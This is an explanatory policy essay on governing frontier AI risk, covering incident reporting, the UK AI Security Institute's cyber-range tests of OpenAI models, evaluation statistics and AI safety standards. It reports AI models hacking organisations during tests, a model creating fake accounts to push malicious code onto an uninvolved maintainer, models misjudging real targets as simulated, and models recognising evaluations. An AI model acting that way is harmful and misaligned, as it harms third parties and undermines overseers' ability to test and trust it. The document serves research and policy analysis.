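No customer was involved in these events. The affected organisations had not agreed to the tests, so no deployer had chosen a bad use that a sector regulator could correct. Laws against hacking generally require that a person knowingly broke in, and nobody seems to have told the models to attack these companies. A government that regulated only AI use would have had to wait until one of the companies told it what had happened.

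Existing development-stage rules did little better. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the OpenAI incident with laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and none of the harms they list occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but three conditions must hold at once.

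The model must have used deception against the developer, and public accounts did not settle whether OpenAI's models hid what they were doing. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, which was arguably the case because the test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment. Finally, the incident must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to meet when the damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that these conditions should not decide whether a company has to report an incident, because officials often need the report to find out whether the conditions are met.

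According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, California officials later said the incident fell below their reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the White House's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. In Britain, the House of Commons' letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that the chair of the Commons science committee had to ask Narayan what reporting requirements, if any, existed.

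Both companies published accounts within weeks, and OpenAI's account led directly to Anthropic's discovery, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. A duty to report would have made such disclosures more dependable, but it would not have revealed the April intrusion any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it. Earlier detection would have required a rule that developers monitor their tests. Anthropic says it would have helped to check for internet access before the tests and watch the logs in real time.

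Such a rule would need careful drafting. Both companies had deliberately switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the tests could measure everything the models could do. A law that required the safeguards at all times would have made the results less informative. It would be better to require secure test environments and monitoring. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if companies have a duty to report only when they carry out a risk assessment, some will carry out fewer or worse assessments. They recommend minimum standards for the assessments and periodic reports on unreleased models.

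### Where a research institute's findings go

In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, listed the risks the institute studies: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems. She then said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and cited data protection, competition and equality law, along with rules for particular sectors. Data protection, competition and equality law have little to do with most of the risks the institute studies; competition law, for example, does not limit how much a model may help someone make a nerve agent.

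If the institute finds a weak safeguard, as in the hypothetical cyberattack test, it can tell the developer, which may or may not repair it. The institute can also tell the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, as Narayan says it does, and they can help protect critical infrastructure. Later, police can arrest a burglar who used the model, and the data protection regulator can penalise a firm that left customer records poorly protected. None of these bodies has a general power to make the developer repair the safeguard before release.

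The hiring tool presents the reverse problem. Regulators have authority over the employer, but hiring bias is not among the risks Lloyd listed, so the government's best model testers may have nothing to offer them. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, described a third kind of failure in May 2026, when she said the institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of these were illegal. The law let the authorities act once the images existed, but it had not stopped the model from making them either.

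Some American state laws require companies to submit their assessments of internal deployment but restrict what the state may share. Arnold and Llerena argue that this information does little good in a state agency with limited authority, since federal officials would handle a threat to national security. The agency may also lack the expertise to interpret the reports, whereas Britain's institute has technical expertise but no power over developers.

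UK AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for the access it needs to produce its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe this arrangement as under threat in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but they judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that several existing practices for managing them had fallen behind. The paper set out new controls that the institute considered urgent. The institute said it was not seeking to mandate them, but would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

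## What safety research can settle

UK AISI can call a safety measure urgent but cannot require it, so its influence depends on how good its evidence is and who acts on that evidence. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network it had designed to resist attack. This test is worth following from start to finish because the institute described the test's faults as well as its result.

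### Choosing the question and building the network

An institute first has to choose which harm to study. The stated purpose in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", but there are far more of these risks than about 200 people can test. Cyberattacks are an obvious choice because criminals already carry them out and Britain has an agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that can act on the findings.

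The testers then need a question that an experiment can answer. Here the question was roughly whether a model could take over the network of a company with good security without human help. An easier version had stopped being useful after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built a series of harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

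Testers call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

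In earlier ranges, the designers left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, which made it more realistic but also made failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, the institute could not have told whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no way in. Once two models had succeeded, the institute knew a way in existed, so a third model's failures became more informative.

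### Running the models

OpenAI let the institute test three models, though companies are free to refuse such access, which is a separate problem. The testers gave each model a high-level goal and left it to plan the attack, carry it out and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its launch.

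Press coverage led with the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect to spend. At $168 each, 12 runs cost about $2,000, so staff time is probably the main expense in such a test.

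The way the models got in also surprised the testers. Both Astra models did what the institute calls "original and experimental security research". They worked out where the network might be weak, tested their ideas, and wrote or fixed software as needed. No model had done this in the institute's earlier ranges.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test because, with them on, a failure could have meant either that the model was unable to attack or that it refused to. The result therefore does not describe the product that most people can use. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, with prompts written to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and may catch some of those users.

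### How much twelve runs can tell

A model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 will not necessarily succeed every time. If the runs are independent and the model has the same probability *p* of success in each, the probability of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². A model with a success rate of about 78% would therefore get a perfect score one time in twenty. For 11 successes out of 11, the corresponding rate is about 76%.

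GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable if, as the institute says, the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would give a success rate of 92%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

By the same standard, a model that failed all 12 of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. An attacker can usually try again, and at a 20% success rate, ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, different prompting or more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

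These calculations cover only the luck involved in attacking one particular network. How far the result applies to real companies is a bigger uncertainty, and more runs on Zero Energy would not reduce it. The conditions of the test affect the comparison in different directions:

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on a comparison with real attacks |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary user of the public model could do |
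| No security team watched the network or responded | Overstates success against a company that would notice |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Overstates their ability to break in from outside |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates what they could do with outside tools and information |
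| Time, tokens and prompting were limited | Understates what a patient attacker could achieve |

The setup error matters most for the question the institute wanted to answer, because the models started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the network, though without login credentials. The result is better evidence that the models can move through a secure network than that they can get into one. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

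Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different test, FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". The model had beaten Zero Energy in every completed run, so neither score is a general measure of hacking ability. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

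### What a success proves

If a model breaks into a network, that shows it can do so under those conditions, even if it fails in later attempts. The institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that fails may still succeed when someone uses better scaffolding.

Evaluations are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that failed on Zero Energy might still help someone make a nerve agent or break into a different kind of network. To call it safe, a tester would need evidence about every serious way it could cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of yet. A developer can say that its model passed certain tests, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model is safe.

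Repeated failures to get dangerous help from a model are still useful evidence. If several skilled teams try hard and all fail, an ordinary criminal will probably struggle too. The evidence is stronger the harder the teams tried, so a report of a failed attempt should include how long they spent and what methods they used.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluations of how a model tends to behave have a further problem, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its makers intend. The figure alone does not show that the model was convinced it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour.

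The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that readers need this information to interpret the safety results.

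Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it does not recognise. If it recognises 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.2% of all tests. In ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate could be close to 5%. To find this gap, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in similar situations when it does and does not suspect a test. That comparison gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

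The Zero Energy result is much less exposed to this problem because a model that suspects a test might deliberately do badly, but it cannot fake a successful attack that the testers can check. Suspicion does make good behaviour and failed attacks less reassuring.

Bad behaviour in a test may also be innocent if the model thought no real person could get hurt. The institute had reason to investigate this after an accident in July 2026. During one of the institute's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone with no part in the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, according to AISI (2026). The attempt did no real-world harm, and the institute has since worked extensively on the security and monitoring of its tests.

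Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations to understand it, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can hurt them.

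### Measuring a risk and accepting it

"Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second criterion.

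The institute had measured the models against a threshold that OpenAI set, and OpenAI also decided what would happen if a model crossed it. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. Given the same test results, another company might have delayed the release, and a government with the power to do so might have forbidden it.

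A model's capability is only one part of the risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to attack companies. If the safeguards stop 99% of them, ten get through, and if half of those succeed, there are five break-ins. If the safeguards stop only 90%, there are 50 break-ins, even though the model is no better at hacking. A test like Zero Energy helps estimate the success rate. The other numbers have to come from police, security agencies, and tests of the safeguards.

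Even perfect estimates would not settle whether five break-ins are too many. The same model may help defenders find and repair flaws before criminals use them. The people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer the break-ins, and a delay has drawbacks too. Researchers can estimate each of these effects, but in a democracy, deciding how to weigh them is normally a job for people whom voters can remove.

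The British government makes a similar distinction. In announcing the institute's first trends report, it said the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". Testers needed only minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later-generation model. They could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested. Ministers might accept these measurements but disagree about whether they are reassuring or alarming.

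Researchers' judgements about what matters affect their work. By choosing to study hacking, the institute gave it more attention than some other harms. Its testers also had to decide what counted as a hardened network. Researchers cannot avoid such choices, but stating them openly can reduce their influence.

### The same dust limit, 42 years apart

In 1970, Congress created separate agencies for workplace safety research and regulation. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces them. Their handling of silica dust shows how long OSHA can take to act on a NIOSH recommendation.

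Workers breathe in crystalline silica when they cut stone, drill concrete or blast surfaces with sand. The dust causes silicosis, a scarring of the lungs, and can also cause lung cancer. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day of up to ten hours. OSHA adopted the same figure in March 2016, averaged over eight hours. Until then it enforced older limits, equivalent to about 100 micrograms in most industries and about 250 in construction and shipyards.

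OSHA asked for public comments on the recommendation in December 1974, but no new limit followed. The Supreme Court then made rule-making harder in 1980, when it struck down a new limit on benzene because OSHA had not shown that workers faced a "significant" risk at existing levels. The lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. It left most of the range between them to the agency's judgement.

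OSHA also had to show that employers could meet the new limit with available technology and at a cost their industries could afford. Silica dust occurs in foundries, on building sites and in many other workplaces, so OSHA needed a great deal of evidence. In 2003, a panel reviewed the effects on small businesses. In 2011, OSHA sent a draft to the White House budget office, which kept it for two and a half years. OSHA published the formal proposal in 2013, held public hearings in 2014 and issued the final rule in 2016.

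Some of the delay improved the evidence. In 1974 the main concern was silicosis, but later studies established that silica causes lung cancer and gave OSHA better estimates of the deaths at each level of exposure. Still, a much earlier rule would very likely have saved many lives. OSHA estimated that the final rule would eventually prevent more than 600 deaths a year, at a cost to employers of about $1 billion a year. Multiplying those deaths by the 42 years of delay would not give a reliable total, because working conditions changed over the period.

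The two agencies also reached the same figure by different reasoning. NIOSH recommended a level that should protect workers from silicosis. OSHA found that a significant risk would remain even at 50 micrograms, but that most workplaces could not feasibly go lower. Its 2016 limit was therefore a decision about how much risk the law would tolerate.

The silica case should caution both sides of the debate about powers in AI, because it shows that a research body can be right for decades without changing the law and that a regulator with full legal powers can take decades to use them. Silica dust stayed the same during that time, but AI models change quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models beat it the first time the institute used it. A finding about a frontier model could therefore be out of date long before a rule-making process of this kind ended.

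### The letter to the prime minister

Advice can work much faster when the person receiving it wants to act. On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. The Prime Minister's Office published their four-page letter the next day, and Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

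In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and the directors said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". The quotations appear in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

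The letter was more definite about current safety techniques, saying that they "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They may still work for those systems, but anyone who expects them to does so without good evidence. A testing body is well placed to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

The main warning is a forecast, so it is harder to check. The sentence Burnham read out contains no probability or date, so it would be difficult to prove wrong. Given an adviser's ordinary duties, I think the directors were still right to give the warning, provided that they stated their doubts.

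 A government that waited for proof might get it only after losing the chance to prepare.

Burnham responded on 30 November with a long list of measures. The Prime Minister's Office said in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". Its four principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain would offer its expertise to other countries.

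The letter was probably not the only cause. Burnham had already spoken to the institute and to the heads of two AI companies in the preceding days. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Some of the measures were direct responses to that attack, including an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The £500 million he mentioned for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services came from the Budget.

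The announcement also imposed no new duty on AI developers, whose models might make cyberattacks easier. Burnham "asked" them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute. The package's binding rules were in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require likely victims of attacks to protect themselves and to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and IT providers.

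The Zero Energy results, published a day later, had a similar effect. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency urged them to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A hospital or a bank can act on that advice without waiting for a new law, but only because the agency published it.

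### Research without publication

The US centre has lost much of this public role. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on what AI models can do. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that by November the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

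The centre was in a weak position to resist. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency was running it as acting director. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

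Both could happen. Closeness to political leaders does not by itself make research unreliable, and UK AISI's directors also write directly to the prime minister. The more important difference is that outsiders can read much of what the British institute finds. Even in Britain, this access depends partly on politicians' goodwill. The November letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and another prime minister might have kept it private.

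A research body that cannot publish its findings can still warn developers and security agencies in private. Some secrecy is necessary anyway, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and companies will not share trade secrets with a body that publishes them. But a tester can usually publish a test's result, conditions and limits while keeping the attack method private.

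If the institute publishes nothing about a test, outsiders cannot check the work. Readers know that a setup error gave the models a head start in Zero Energy because the institute disclosed it. In a secret report, the same error might have misled the few officials who read it, with no outside expert to catch it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a model missing from the published results did well, did badly, or was never tested.

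Publishing only some test results could be worse than publishing none. Suppose a centre tests ten models and finds serious problems in three. If officials release only the favourable reports, the public sees seven good results and no bad ones, even if every report is accurate. Requiring the centre to publish a summary of every completed test within a fixed time, with exceptions for dangerous details, would prevent this.

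Publication also lets people keep pressing a government on advice it has ignored. NIOSH's dust limit had no legal force, but because it was public, unions and doctors could keep asking why the legal limit was so much looser. A confidential recommendation would have been easier to forget. The White House has also decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). Because both the framework and the centre's findings are secret, Congress and the public cannot judge whether officials acted sensibly on what the testers told them.

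## How safety standards come to bind

A published test result describes one model at one time. To get comparable results from the next model, testers have to agree on how to run the test, and they usually record that agreement in a standard. Standards are voluntary by default, but many companies end up having to follow them, often without a legislative vote on their contents.

### Four kinds of standard

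Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, sorts standards by purpose. Four kinds matter most for AI safety:

- A terminology standard fixes what words mean. It could define "internal deployment", so that a company whose engineers use an unreleased model knows whether a rule on deployment applies.
- A measurement standard sets out how to run a test. For the hypothetical cyberattack evaluation, it could specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model may use.
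- A management standard sets out what an organisation should do and record, such as who approves a release and how staff respond to an incident.
- A performance threshold sets the result that counts as good enough. It might require a model to fail in at least 95% of its attempts to break into a test network.

Fort also lists interface standards, which let systems work together, and groups measurement and performance standards because they overlap. It is better to separate these two when asking who should decide, because how to measure something is mainly a technical question, whereas a performance threshold depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

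The biased hiring tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. A common measurement divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.8. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, so the tool would just pass, but it would fail under a limit of 0.9. Statisticians can check the ratio, but they have no special authority to choose between the two limits.

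### Who writes them

The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and they run a joint committee on AI in which each country has one vote. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members, had published 31 standards and was preparing 35 more. According to Fort, it works slowly and usually revises a standard only every five years. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, so a small firm or a campaigner may have to pay to read one.

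The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, do similar work for Europe. They are also private, but EU law gives some of their standards a special legal effect.

NIST, a government agency, publishes its own voluntary texts. The best known in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, which is closest to a management standard. It groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility for risks), map (identify risks in their setting), measure (assess them) and manage (decide what to do about them). Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

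Even a framework without thresholds can be politically contentious. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A company following the revised version could still look for those issues, but the framework would no longer prompt it to.

NIST also works on measurement. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A model may score well on a public test only because the answers were in its training data, so a test is more informative when it uses data that developers have not seen.

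### What an institute can contribute

AI safety institutes know more about testing frontier models than most standards bodies do. ISO's members are mostly generalists who consult companies and other interested parties in their own countries, which Fort thinks leaves them open to capture by industry. As a public body with no product to sell, an institute could give them technical advice. Fort proposes three ways for institutes to cooperate and rates each on how fast it could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it would have.

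| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

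In the first model, institutes would write the standards themselves and could later submit them to ISO and IEC. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do this. In the second, they would negotiate with Chinese counterparts, mainly to build trust and agree on a minimum level of safety. In the third, they would advise their national standards body or have one of their experts nominated to a working group. This would be the easiest model to arrange, since the committee already exists, but also the slowest.

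The ratings are Fort's judgements. Politics has since weakened the case for the first model, which assumed like-minded signatories. The US centre is now instructed to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, so its partners have reason to doubt that its proposals are purely technical. Cooperation on measurement, which the institutes' network has concentrated on, is probably easier to sustain than a shared threshold. Britain has promised new international standards, and its attempt to deliver them will show whether governments can agree on more than measurement.

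### From voluntary text to legal duty

A legislature can refer to a standard in a statute, as Texas did in its 2025 AI act. Under the act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The guidance is still voluntary, but a company that ignores every such framework gives up a possible defence.

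California's SB 53 refers to standards more loosely. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice. The act does not name a standard or require developers to adopt one, but they must follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that writes a NIST test method into its framework must then use that method. It can change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

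Governments can also bind their suppliers through contracts. The Pentagon requires defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security requirements. A government could also buy only AI models that had been through a standard test. This needs no new regulator, but it has little influence on developers that do not want government business.

Private buyers can do the same. A hospital might require an AI vendor to follow a management standard and sue for breach of contract if the vendor did not. A patient harmed by the product would usually have no claim under that contract. Following a standard also does not always protect the seller. In the James Elliott Construction case, an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had swollen beneath a youth centre. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Irish court did not have to find the rock fit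 to sell, even if it met the relevant European standard.

A standard can also matter in a negligence suit, because the court has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. A victim can use a company's failure to follow a standard as evidence of carelessness, and a company can use its compliance as evidence of care, but neither is usually conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on working radios. The court found the owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A developer that met a weak industry standard for testing could also be found liable. But a victim can sue for negligence only after suffering harm, and has to show that the carelessness caused it.

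### The European route in full

EU law has the most developed system for giving standards legal force. Since 1985, EU legislators have often confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. For example, it requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a figure.

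The process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover particular requirements of the act.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend and advise on the law but cannot vote. Outsiders can comment on the drafts during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law. Its criteria include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
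4. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard" with legal effect.
5. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* makes clear that the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that it meets those requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is safer, so it has much of the practical effect of a rule even though it is formally voluntary.

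The presumption matters more because vendors of recruitment tools assess their own compliance under the act, with no outside body checking before sale. For some other products, the law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product has a high-risk AI component, they can do so only if such standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, cover all the act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment if a standard is missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text.

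### A law that waited for its standards

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

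Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI published in 2023, but the Commission ruled that it did not meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. One reason was that ISO and the act define risk differently. ISO generally defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Even a terminology standard can therefore affect whose interests count. For example, a hiring tool that discriminates without anyone noticing may pose little risk to its vendor's objectives but a serious risk to job applicants.

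The first harmonised standard under the act, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the original request. The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. A management standard can require a vendor to check for bias and record the findings without setting a limit on the gap between men and women. The other standards were still in development in October.

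BSI, Britain's national standards body, has issued the same text as a British Standard (*BS EN 18286:2026*, 2026). A British vendor can follow it to prepare for the EU market or to reassure customers. But Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act to give the standard legal force, so following it brings no presumption of conformity with British law.

The delays also changed the law. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for recruitment tools and similar high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk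 systems and that the EU only gained time by postponing the rules.

The postponement exposed a weakness in relying on private committees to write the standards, whether or not the act demands too much. The committees missed their deadline, so people affected by high-risk AI will get the act's protection 16 months later than legislators had planned. As a fallback, the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A firmer commitment to use the fallback after a missed deadline would have given the committees less influence over when the law took effect.

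### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards for high-risk systems do not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Developers can instead use a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, researchers and campaigners. Most big Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

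The code and a harmonised standard are both voluntary, and both give developers a practical way to show compliance. But only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research points out. A developer that signs the code has a recognised way to explain its compliance to the EU AI Office, which enforces these rules, but the office does not have to presume that the developer complies. A developer that does not sign must show that it has another adequate way to meet the same legal duties.

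The original act would also have let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must instead assess whether the code covers the act's obligations and publish its conclusion, which is a weaker endorsement.

The code took less than a year from the first meeting to publication, much less time than the standards. One reason may be that it leaves many of the hardest decisions to developers. Its safety chapter requires a developer to define and justify its own risk levels and its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but lets them choose those thresholds. In both places, the law can hold a company to a threshold it chose itself.

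### Who should choose the threshold

Critics object that this puts political choices in the hands of companies and unelected experts. A threshold determines how much risk the public must bear, and voters cannot remove the members of a standards committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21's work, and asked for the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes to be made public.

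The Commission replied that the work needed people with industry expertise, and that companies would be the standards' main users. It also cited a questionnaire from the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because a headcount does not show who had time to write the drafts, and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

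Other interests have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, but that covers all its work on standards, not only AI.

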